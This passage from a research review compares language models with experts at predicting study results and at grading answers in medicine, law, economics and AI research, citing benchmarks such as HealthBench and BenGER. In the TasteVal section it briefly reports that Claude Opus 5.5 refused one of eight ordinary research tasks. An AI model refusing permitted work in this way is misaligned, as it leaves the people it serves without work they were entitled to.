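| Model | All 26 three-option cases | The 8 counter-intuitive ones |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 51.7% | 43.2% |

Only GPT-4.1, the oldest model, did worse on the surprising findings than on the full set. A made-up consensus had a larger effect. When the prompt said that analysts agreed the policy had done nothing, accuracy on the three-option cases fell from 72% to 34%. Telling the models that they were experienced econometricians lowered it to 53%, mostly because they answered too often that there was no significant change.

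He found no link between accuracy and the study's citation count, and inferred that the models had learned the findings but failed to reason with them. That inference is too strong, because he deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the training text, so their prominence varied less and a link would be harder to detect. Citations are also only a rough guide to what a model has memorised. Asking each model directly what the study found would be a better test.

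### Carrying a finding into the wrong setting

A real study of a slightly different situation can also create a misleading expectation. For example, a rise in the minimum wage may reduce employment in one labour market but not in another. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell when such a result applies in another setting.

The researchers extracted 10,490 findings from papers later published in leading economics and finance journals. For the test on context, they matched 415 pairs of findings about the same or a comparable relationship in different settings. They gave the model the first study's setting and result, then asked it to predict the second study's result. It could answer that the effect was positive, negative, mixed or not statistically significant.

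The two studies agreed in 291 pairs and disagreed in 124. To measure the influence of the first result, Lee and colleagues also asked the same questions without it, and again with an unrelated finding in its place. The 19 models averaged:

| | No earlier finding | Unrelated finding | Related finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Studies agree** | 83.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| **Studies disagree** | 55.8% | 51.8% | 44.3% |

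An unrelated finding lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both rows, so extra text alone does a little harm. The related finding raised accuracy when the studies agreed and lowered it when they disagreed. When they disagreed, the share of answers that repeated the first study's result rose from 28% to 44%.

This mechanism differs from a commonsense prior because the misleading result was in the prompt. It is also an overuse of a sensible strategy. Copying the first result every time would have been right in 70% of the pairs, and an economist who knew nothing else about the second setting would do well to start from it.

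The first column shows that even without an earlier finding to copy, the models were 27.5 points less accurate on the studies that disagreed with it. Some of these studies may be exceptions to a pattern that the models had learned. But in 74 of the 124 pairs, at least one of the results was mixed or not significant, and models are bad at predicting both kinds. In the researchers' tests, they were right about only 19% of the non-significant results. They seem biased towards predicting that a policy will have an effect, perhaps because the literature they were trained on mostly reports effects.

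Newer models were much better, though the improvement was uneven. When the studies disagreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 66% and GPT-5.2 48%, while the small Qwen3 8B was right only 14% of the time. The 44% average is therefore a poor guide to how the best models perform. Increasing reasoning beyond a low setting gave no consistent benefit.

Three economists each answered ten questions per task. They scored 47% on the pairs that disagreed, while the commercial models scored 36% on the same questions. When the researchers had secretly falsified the first study's result, the economists scored 23% and the models 50%. With so few people and questions, these figures mainly show that the task is hard for both economists and models.

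### Errors that lean in one political direction

Economists with different political views often expect different effects from the same policy. If training gave a model one side's expectations, its mistakes should favour that side. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) looks for this bias in the same collection of findings.

The researchers asked four language models what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched one of these expectations in 878 cases, the interventionist one in 507 and the free-market one in 371. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of the classifications and accepted more than 93% of them.

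Across 20 models, average accuracy was 70.3% when the result matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% when it matched the market one. The gap was in the same direction for 17 of the models. When the researchers compared questions of similar estimated difficulty on the same topics, the gap was still 9.5 points, down from 10.5.

A gap like this can arise without any political leaning. Suppose a forecaster can't tell the findings apart but knows that 57.7% of the published results favour intervention, and so predicts that side at random 57.7% of the time. The forecaster would be right on 57.7% of the interventionist results and 42.3% of the market ones, a gap of about 15 points. Among the models' predictions that matched either side, 59.5% favoured intervention, close to the true share.

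On average, a model was wrong on about 150 of the 507 interventionist results and about 150 of the 371 market ones. Lee and colleagues do find that wrong answers leaned slightly towards intervention, more so in open-weight models, and that a gap remains after controlling for topic, difficulty and the direction of the effect. The models may well have some bias towards intervention, but it is probably smaller than the headline gap suggests.

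The gap also varied by subject and model. It was 20 points for healthcare but only 1 point for trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, among the newest models in the study, were slightly more accurate on the market results. Someone using a model to assess policy research could mistake a wrong prediction about healthcare for a summary of the evidence, because nothing in the answer shows that it came from an expectation.

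### Predictions on which models beat experts

Expectations learned from a large literature can also make models better than specialists. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and had specialists edit a copy of each to report a different result, such as a decrease instead of an increase. Fifteen models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. People with the most expertise on a given question reached 66.2%.

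The researchers never asked the models a question. They calculated each abstract's *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each piece of text, given what came before)

These were modest models even in 2024, and some with only 7 billion parameters matched much larger ones. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models also did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they probably weren't relying on clumsy editing to find the answer.

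For this test, the researchers used published results without picking out surprising ones, so test-takers needed a good sense of what usually happens. By contrast, the familiar diagnosis is wrong in every trap case in *MedEinst*.

Suppose 90% of the cases in some field follow the usual pattern. A model that always predicts the pattern will score 90% on a random sample and zero on the exceptions. An expert who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of case will score lower than the model on the random sample but much higher on the exceptions. A study that uses a random sample and a study that uses only exceptions can therefore both be accurate about the same model, and an average score on ordinary cases doesn't show how the model will handle unusual ones.

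*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, including for studies that were not public when its training data ended. But it systematically overestimated effect sizes, which resembles the economic models' tendency not to predict null results.

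Knowing when to distrust the pattern is a separate skill. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, models were right 14 to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which outcomes they were able to predict: their accuracy rose from about 5% on those they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence. Luo and colleagues did find that their models were more accurate when more confident, but they measured confidence from the difference in perplexity, which users don't normally see.

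### Choosing experiments with feedback

The strongest recent result in the models' favour comes from AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well experts and models decide which experiment to run next. They set eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard. A separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code for both experts and models, so programming skill made no difference.

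Each participant had 40 hours on one powerful chip. The main measure compares how much of that time the two sides needed to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = (expert's computing time) / (model's computing time)

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It therefore needed less than half the experts' computing time. The score is an average over seven tasks, because the model refused one. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

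Knowing the usual methods was an advantage in these tasks. A language model classified 540 of the models' submissions, and all of them tuned, combined or adapted published methods without adding a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions. Participants also received a score after each experiment, based on a validation set (data held back to check progress). A model that chose the wrong method would soon get a poor score and could try another. In *MedEinst*, a model gets no such feedback after it diagnoses a collapsed lung.

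Jaffe and Sherburn tested the importance of feedback by hiding the scoring method and the validation scores on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had also been able to see the scores, so these figures understate how the models would compare with experts working under the same restrictions. Still, both models lost more than half their efficiency, as one would expect if feedback had been correcting their mistakes.

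Predicting results without running the experiments was harder. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment and earlier scores from the same project, then asked them to predict the next score. The best models closed only about half the gap between guessing that the score would stay the same and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Much of their advantage over the experts therefore seems to come from learning quickly as results arrive.

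The best experts still had one advantage because they first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake a chance improvement for a real one. The feedback did not correct this failure to check whether the evidence was strong enough.

Professional judgements often can't be checked against a measured outcome. Researchers at Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model must pick the better proposal in each pair. Nobody had run the projects, so the answer key records experienced researchers' preferences. The team estimates that other researchers would agree with it 77% of the time. A model whose answer differs from such a key may have followed a misleading pattern, or it may have taken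 one side of a question on which competent people disagree.

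## How model graders compare with clinicians

Medicine is a good field for testing model graders because several studies have had clinicians and models grade the same answers, and have also measured how often the clinicians agree with one another.

### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, who averaged about 10 and 15 years of experience respectively. The researchers wrote 25 prompts for each field, on topics such as food allergies and depression, and collected one answer to each prompt from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts chose the better answer in each pair and explained why. GPT-4, acting as the judge, did the same without a reference answer.

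The researchers also tried an *expert persona*, a prompt that tells the judge to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist. Later they put the same pairs to ten lay people per field. These are the rates of agreement on which answer was better overall:

| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts with each other** | 75% | 72% |
| **Experts with GPT-4** | 64% | 60% |
| **Experts with GPT-4, expert persona** | 68% | 64% |
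| **Lay people with GPT-4** | 80% | 80% |
| **Lay people with GPT-4, expert persona** | 76% | 76% |

A judge that picked at random would agree with the experts half the time, so GPT-4 did only a little better than guessing. The persona raised agreement by 4 percentage points in each field, but that is only one prompt out of 25, so it is very weak evidence that personas help.

The experts and the judge also compared the answers on particular criteria. Without the persona, their agreement ranged from 55% on clarity in dietetics to 80% on accuracy in mental health. With the persona, their agreement on clarity in mental health fell from 70% to 40%. Each percentage comes from only about ten questions, so the fall could come from changed verdicts on three questions.

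The explanations are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian objected to an answer that presented the ketogenic diet as healthy for someone with diabetes instead of warning of its dangers. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. A third expert preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and a long list of symptoms could cause needless worry. GPT-4 often missed such harms. In its explanations, it mostly repeated details from the answers and praised the answers for being thorough.

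These errors probably have more than one cause. GPT-4 may not have known the risks of the diet, or it may have known them but not applied that knowledge. The study did not test its knowledge separately, so either explanation is possible. The disagreement about clarity seems more likely to come from an ambiguous criterion combined with a preference for detailed writing, since the clinicians took "clear" to mean simple and brief while GPT-4 took it to mean comprehensive.

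GPT-4 may agree more closely with lay people because it has learned their idea of good health advice, which would be a kind of commonsense prior. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the agreement comes from training on lay people's preferences. But GPT-4 and the lay people may simply have chosen the longer or more polished answer.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old. The usual method of medical grading has changed too. Many newer benchmarks have the judge check an answer against one specific criterion at a time, rather than choose the better answer overall. This leaves less room for the judge's general impression to affect the grade.

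### How HealthBench checks its grader

The best-known benchmark of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote its rubrics. A model grader receives a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, and decides only whether the answer meets the criterion. To check the grader, physicians made the same decision for 34 of the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. About 94% of the cases received verdicts from exactly two physicians.

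HealthBench and its successors measure agreement with *macro F1*, also called balanced F1. It starts from a separate score for each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met":

F1 = 2 × (times both graders gave the verdict) / (times one gave it + times the other gave it)

Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, so a judge can't do well just by giving the more common verdict every time. Take the earlier example of an expert and a judge who each passed 80 answers out of 100 and agreed on 74. F1 is 134/160, or 0.84, for passes but only 14/40, or 0.35, for fails, so macro F1 is 0.59. When two graders pass the same share of answers, macro F1 converts directly into Cohen's kappa:

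kappa = 2 × (macro F1) − 1

A macro F1 of 0.5 is therefore chance level, and 0.75 corresponds to a kappa of 0.5. The conversion is only approximate when one grader is stricter than the other.

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. The physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though agreement was not high in either case, with a kappa of roughly 0.4.

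### Disagreement that no judge could remove

The physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. When two physicians disagree, a judge can agree with only one of them, so even an ideal judge could match individual physicians on at most about 89% of verdicts (100 minus half of 22.5). That is still higher than the 77.5% rate at which the physicians agreed with each other. A judge can therefore agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without knowing more medicine than they do, as long as it is consistent and avoids one-off mistakes.

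Something similar may have happened in MedHELM, another medical evaluation that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, where a jury of LLM judges reached a reliability of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the difference to the jury's consistency rather than better judgement.

The physicians' raw agreement of 77.5% also overstates how consistent they were. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would have agreed about 65% of the time. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only about 0.36.

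Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so lenient and strict physicians are not the main reason for the disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% lies in the individual cases. This last share includes more than disagreement over difficult medicine, because verdicts also vary when some answers meet a criterion and others don't. The 22.5% is a safer guide to how much a judge can't fix.

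Borgohain and Mariathas then looked at what made physicians disagree. A separate group of physicians had tagged many of the conversations according to whether they involved uncertainty, and of what kind:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|
| **None** | 13.2% |
| **Medicine itself is unsettled** | 13.4% |
| **Missing context or ambiguous wording** | 28.0% |

Physicians can evidently agree on how to grade an answer to an unsettled question. They disagree more when the question leaves out facts, perhaps because each assumes different facts. Writing better questions should remove some of this disagreement, but probably not much, because the tags explained only about 3% of the variation.

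Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. HealthBench can't measure this because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Newer judges beside physicians

In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.1's grading with that of physicians. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each. Two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, graded answers from 11 models to 250 of the cases, which gave 82,500 verdicts per group. GPT-5.1 graded the same answers. Its macro F1 was 0.779 against the first group and 0.738 against the second. The two groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.772, so GPT-5.1 was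 nearly as close to the physicians as they were to one another.

The much smaller Qwen3-8B did slightly better than GPT-5.1, averaging 0.777, and reached 0.826 after training on physicians' verdicts. That training used other models' answers to what seem to be the same 250 cases, so the trained model might do less well on new cases.

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested even newer judges on 79 HealthBench conversations that they had adapted to Japanese medical practice, with 1,022 criteria. Two physicians marked an answer to each conversation, and the team settled the physicians' disagreements to produce a final key. Nine judge set-ups scored between 0.795, for GPT-6.1-Sol, and 0.851, for Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850. The physicians' agreement with each other was 0.756.

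All nine judges scored above the physicians' 0.756, but the figures measure different things. The team scored the judges against a key from which it had removed individual physicians' slips, while the 0.756 comes from comparing one physician's unrevised marks with another's. Against the same final key, the two sets of physicians' marks scored 0.858 and 0.898. Those scores are somewhat inflated, because the team built the key from these marks. The best judges therefore did about as well as a single physician or slightly worse.

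Hisada and colleagues also ran a fairer check on 52 English cases for which HealthBench's original grades are public. Here the judges did a little worse than a second physician would. The comparisons that use unrevised marks on both sides are:

| Answers | Judge | Judge with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HealthBench** | GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.57 to 0.73, by theme |
| **ClinConsensus** | GPT-5.1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
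| **ClinConsensus** | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| **HealthBench, 52 cases** | Hisada and colleagues' judges | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |

When these judges erred, they tended to be too strict. GPT-5.1 marked 37% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. In the Japanese study, every judge gave lower scores than the final key. The average difference was 0.05 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.22 for GPT-6.1-Sol, on a scale where full marks are 1.

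Some of this disagreement probably comes from ambiguous criteria. In ClinConsensus, the physicians disagreed most about broadly plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or what to monitor. Whether an implied warning is enough depends more on how the criterion is worded than on medicine.

Letting a judge reason first did not help either. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.820 and 0.825 with two levels of reasoning, compared with 0.851 without.

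These averages don't show how the judges handle exceptions to the usual advice. Testing that would require a judge to grade the same advice for both patients in pairs like those researchers have used to study diagnosis by models.

### Failed answers that judges passed

Other model judges have been far too lenient. In *CLExEval* (2026), Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues made five versions of each of 40 rare diagnostic cases, ranging from the full story to one without its main clues. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, a small medical model, gave a diagnosis and their reasoning for each version. Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns scored the results from 0 to 1.

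The researchers then gathered 142 failures, which the clinicians had scored at 0.25 or lower, and gave them to four judges. Each judge saw the case, the rubric, the model's full output and the correct diagnosis. A score of at least 0.75 counted as a pass. The *false-pass rate* is the share of wrong answers that a judge marks as correct:

| Judge | Failures passed | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
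| **HuatuoGPT-o1 8B** | 138 of 138 | 100% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 126 of 142 | 89% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B** | 80 of 141 | 57% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 68 of 142 | 48% |

The totals differ because two of the judges sometimes gave no valid score. None of the four was a frontier model in 2026, and three had only 8 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence of how a judge such as Claude Opus 5.5 would mark. The medical specialist model passed everything, so medical training does not guarantee strict marking.

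Ajmal M. and colleagues attribute the difference to a preference for fluent writing. The clinicians' scores give this some support. When GPT-4o-mini had the fewest clues, they still scored its communication at 0.88, although its diagnostic precision fell to 0.45. Cai and colleagues also found experimentally that a plausible explanation makes judges more willing to accept a wrong answer.

But a false-pass rate alone can't show that fluency caused the judges to pass wrong answers. A judge that passed every answer, however badly written, would have the same record as HuatuoGPT-o1. Testing whether fluency was responsible would require comparing that rate with the judges' pass rate on good answers, or on the same wrong answers in clumsier prose.

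Missing knowledge is a less obvious explanation, because the judges were given the correct diagnosis. However, they still had to recognise when an answer was a different diagnosis. In one case, they gave HuatuoGPT-o1 full marks for answering duodenal atresia, a blockage in the first part of the intestine, when the correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach.

It may also have been unclear which part of the output the judges should grade. In the case above, HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning mentioned signs of the right condition before the model gave the wrong diagnosis. The correct diagnosis appeared in the reasoning for 69% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong diagnoses and 44% of HuatuoGPT-o1's. A judge that searched the whole output for a match with the answer key could have found one in the reasoning and marked the wrong diagnosis correct.

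### Instructions and rubrics that mark good answers wrong

A judge can also be too harsh because it follows its prompt exactly. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) studied model-written notes of 100 doctor-patient conversations to find out how many of the claims in them were *hallucinations*, meaning that the model had invented them. The notes follow a standard format that records the patient's account, the examination, the doctor's assessment and the plan.

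The first prompt told the judge to flag any claim that nobody had stated explicitly in the conversation. The judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average, while human annotators flagged 10.4%. Many of the claims it flagged were normal medical writing. In one conversation, a patient reported nausea but no vomiting, and the judge rejected "nausea without emesis" because nobody had said "emesis", the medical word for vomiting. The patient took Zestril, and the judge rejected "lisinopril", which is the same drug. It also rejected a plan to avoid penicillin when treating a stomach infection, although the patient had said he was allergic to it.

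The second prompt allowed synonyms, standard summaries and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw. The researchers also gave the judge relevant entries from medical dictionaries and drug lists. The average fell to 9.1%.

The main cause here was the instruction to treat unstated claims as inventions, which the judge followed. Missing knowledge may also have contributed, for example if the judge didn't know that Zestril is lisinopril. But the researchers changed the prompt and added the reference material at the same time, so the study can't separate the two effects. Nothing in the study points to a commonsense prior.

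The similarity between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Two graders can flag similar shares of claims without flagging the same claims, and Vachhani and colleagues do not report how often the grader and the annotators agreed on individual claims.

Relaxing the criterion to remove one error can let a commonsense prior cause another, as their sample note shows. The patient with the allergy said he had smoked for about 15 years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, so the note is right only if he smoked a pack a day, which he never said. That is a common assumption about smokers, and a judge told to accept reasonable inferences could easily let it through.

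Rubrics can be wrong for the place where a patient lives. Hisada and colleagues compared rubrics they had adapted for Japan with plain Japanese translations of the originals. In one conversation, originally from Brazil, the user had chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling 119, the Japanese emergency number. The answer scored 0.51 on the translated rubric, which still required the Brazilian numbers, and 0.84 on the adapted one. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about calling an ambulance and 48 met the adapted one.

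For conversations that were the same in both versions, changing a criterion's text reversed 17.7% of verdicts on the same answers. Grading unchanged criteria a second time reversed 7.3%, so some of the 17.7% is noise in the judge.

Over a third of the problems that the Japanese team corrected during quality control were already in HealthBench's rubrics. In one conversation, a breastfeeding mother asks when to take her antidepressant so that she feels less groggy. One criterion deducts 10 points for advising her to skip or split doses without consulting her psychiatrist, while another awards 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose if she is becoming tired. Different physicians wrote the two criteria, and HealthBench merged their rubrics. A judge that applied both criteria perfectly would add and deduct points for the same advice, so improving the judge would not fix the problem.

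### Agreement across the wider literature

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies, published up to February 2026, that used LLM judges in health care. The most common judge was GPT-4o. Percentage agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% (median 83%) in 13 studies that reported it, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 (median 0.78) in ten that reported it.

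These kappas are much higher than the roughly 0.3 to 0.5 that judges reached on HealthBench and ClinConsensus, probably mainly because the tasks differ. The kappa of 0.88 was for judging the quality of medical images, and agreement tended to be lower for subjective tasks such as grading counselling.

Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easier because, when the experts are divided between two answers, either answer counts as agreement.

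The review gives examples of several kinds of failure, though the medians don't show how common each one is. Some judges rewarded fluent or well-organised text despite factual errors. In work on assigning diagnostic codes, judges confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones. This suggests a lack of specialist knowledge, and it made the models they graded look better than they were. A judge based on GPT-4o changed the problem it was meant to check and solved the new one instead. Judges may also overlook mistakes by models from their own family, because related models can share gaps in knowledge.

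One result comes closer to testing commonsense priors. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78, but it fell to 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. The model could have matched the familiar concept and missed the alteration, or detected the alteration but failed to determine whether it mattered. Asking the model about the altered fact on its own would help distinguish these explanations.

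## How model graders compare with experts in law, finance and mathematics

Researchers have compared model graders with experts in law, finance and mathematics, mostly on small samples. An answer in law is usually an argument, and two competent examiners can give the same argument very different marks. Financial analysis also involves judgement, while a mathematical proof is supposed to be either right or wrong.

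### Two law examinations with opposite results

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts. In one part of the examination for lawyers who want to join it, candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models write this judgment (GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters). The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments. GPT-4o's prompt included the scoring criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

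| Judgment written by | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee, use of law (out of 30) | GPT-4o, use of law (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| **Bielik** | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o passed them all easily. GPT-4o was too lenient and also barely distinguished between the judgments. Its highest and lowest scores were only 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee, so raising the pass mark would not have solved the problem.

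The central issue in the case was whether the public buyer should have asked a bidder for missing documents, as one paragraph of the procurement law required. Bielik relied on the next paragraph of the law instead, and so misidentified the issue. GPT-4o identified this error, called it "a minor discrepancy" and deducted 2 points out of 30. Missing knowledge of the rule can't explain the mark, because GPT-4o had been given the right answer and had found the mistake. Its comments suggest that it underestimated how serious the mistake was.

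The grader's prompt described each criterion briefly, without saying which mistakes should lose most of the marks, and left out the official rule that a fundamental error fails the whole judgment. Good style may also have influenced the grader. The committee members admitted that the judgments had impressed them at first, and said of GPT-4.1's that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

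Karp and colleagues conclude that language models are "fundamentally incapable of replacing a human judge", meaning a judge who decides cases, and that using them as examiners in law is premature without human checks. Their test supports only the much narrower conclusion that GPT-4o, with this prompt, was unfit to mark these three judgments. It covered one case, one grading prompt and one 2024 grading model. Models wrote all three judgments and all three were bad, so the test does not show whether GPT-4o would have given a competent lawyer's judgment a higher mark. The committee also knew that models had written the judgments, because the law prevented the researchers from presenting them anonymously, but its members said the judgments were so poor that this made no difference.

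*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, May 2026), a study of German law, suggests the opposite. It collected written solutions to 15 examination cases and selected three for each case: one by a person working unaided, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The main model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same criteria and had an expert's solution for comparison.

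German law examinations suit this kind of study because their grading is known to be inconsistent. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' examinations. On a scale from 0 to 18, with a pass mark of 4, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by 6.5 points on average. A model grader could therefore differ from one examiner by several points and still be within the normal range of disagreement between examiners.

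On the 30 solutions that people wrote, with or without AI, GPT-5.4-mini's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' averages, and its pass and fail decisions agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.60. Its average score differed from theirs by only 0.01 points out of 100, so it showed no overall tendency to grade generously or harshly. GPT-4o's average in the Polish test was 63 points too high.

On a typical solution, GPT-5.4-mini's score was 10.8 points from the reviewers' average, while the highest and lowest reviewers were 23.9 points apart. The researchers conclude that the judge falls within the spread of human opinion. That is probably right, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, since the gap between the highest and lowest of three scores is naturally larger than one score's distance from an average. If reviewers' scores follow a bell curve, three of them will be 23.9 points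 apart on average when the standard deviation is about 14. A fourth reviewer would then typically be this far from the average of the other three:

14.1 × √(1 + 1/3) × √(2/π) ≈ 13 points

By that standard, GPT-5.4-mini was slightly closer to the consensus than another human reviewer would have been. On the 15 solutions written by models, it was typically 13.1 points from the consensus, about the same as a human.

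The German and Polish studies differ in several ways, any of which could explain the better result. GPT-5.4-mini is a much newer model than GPT-4o. Its instructions described what earns high, middling and low marks on each of ten criteria, and ruled out marks for legal buzzwords without an argument. The German solutions also ranged from poor to good. Both judges had the right answer, so access to it can't explain the difference.

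The German reviewers were mostly at about the level of the first state examination, which law students take at the end of their studies, while the Polish committee consisted of experienced adjudicators. The German result therefore shows that a model can grade much like an advanced law student, but gives less evidence about whether it can grade like a senior judge.

### Could the judge replace a reviewer?

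A judge's scores can follow the average of several reviewers' scores even if the judge is a worse choice than any one of those reviewers. Nagl and colleagues therefore also used the *alternative annotator test*, a stricter procedure that compares the judge with each reviewer in turn.

The researchers remove one reviewer and look at the solutions that this person graded. For each one, they check whether the removed reviewer's score or the judge's score is closer to the scores of the reviewers who remain. They then calculate:

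reviewer's advantage = (share of solutions where the reviewer is at least as close) − (share where the judge is at least as close)

The judge wins against this reviewer if the data show convincingly that the reviewer's advantage is below 0.15. The test allows this small margin because a model is cheaper than a person. A judge passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers, in this case three of the five.

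One reviewer graded 19 of the solutions that people had written. GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close as this reviewer to the other reviewers' grades on 13 of them, and the reviewer was closer on 6. The reviewer's advantage was therefore −0.37, a clear win for the judge. Another reviewer graded 14 solutions. GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close on 8 and the reviewer was closer on 6, but with so few solutions the difference was not statistically significant, so it did not count as a win.

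The researchers tested six judges. The table also shows how often each was at least as close as the human it was compared with, adding up all five reviewers:

| Judge | Wins, people's solutions | At least as close | Wins, models' solutions | At least as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 3 of 5 | 61% | 0 of 5 | 40% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 3 of 5 | 54% | 1 of 5 | 64% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2 of 5 | 58% | 0 of 5 | 47% |
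| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 2 of 5 | 57% | 0 of 5 | 27% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 1 of 5 | 56% | 0 of 5 | 47% |
| **Qwen3.5 397B** | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 29% |

Two judges passed the test on solutions written by people, and none passed it on solutions written by models. Both results are uncertain. The procedure's designers recommend 50 to 100 graded items per reviewer, but these reviewers had each graded 13 to 21 human-written solutions that a judge had also scored, and only 7 to 11 model-written ones. When the researchers resampled the solutions, they couldn't rule out a failing result for any of the judges.

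On solutions written by models, Claude Opus 4.7 was at least as close as the human in 29 of 45 comparisons, a better rate than on solutions written by people, but it won against only one reviewer. With so few solutions by models, a judge could do well in the comparisons and still fail to win. Nagl and colleagues describe a broad drop across all six judges on these solutions. The number of wins fell for five of them, and Qwen had none to lose, but Opus's rate in the comparisons did not fall.

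GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers fell to 0.64 and its kappa to 0.40. Gemini and Qwen scored other models' solutions 18 and 17 points higher than the reviewers did on average, compared with 7 and 9 points higher for solutions by people. The reviewers agreed with each other on these solutions roughly as well as on those that people had written unaided, so the material wasn't unusually hard to grade. Researchers mostly use LLM judges on answers written by models, so the weaker results are more relevant.

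Model graders and experts agreed most on criteria with a clear structure and least on presentation and form. They also disagreed where a solution reached its conclusion by a different route from the expert's. In German law, a different conclusion can earn full marks if the argument for it is sound, and the prompt included this rule. A judge that relies too much on the expert's solution will mark down a sound alternative, even if the judge has no commonsense prior against that alternative.

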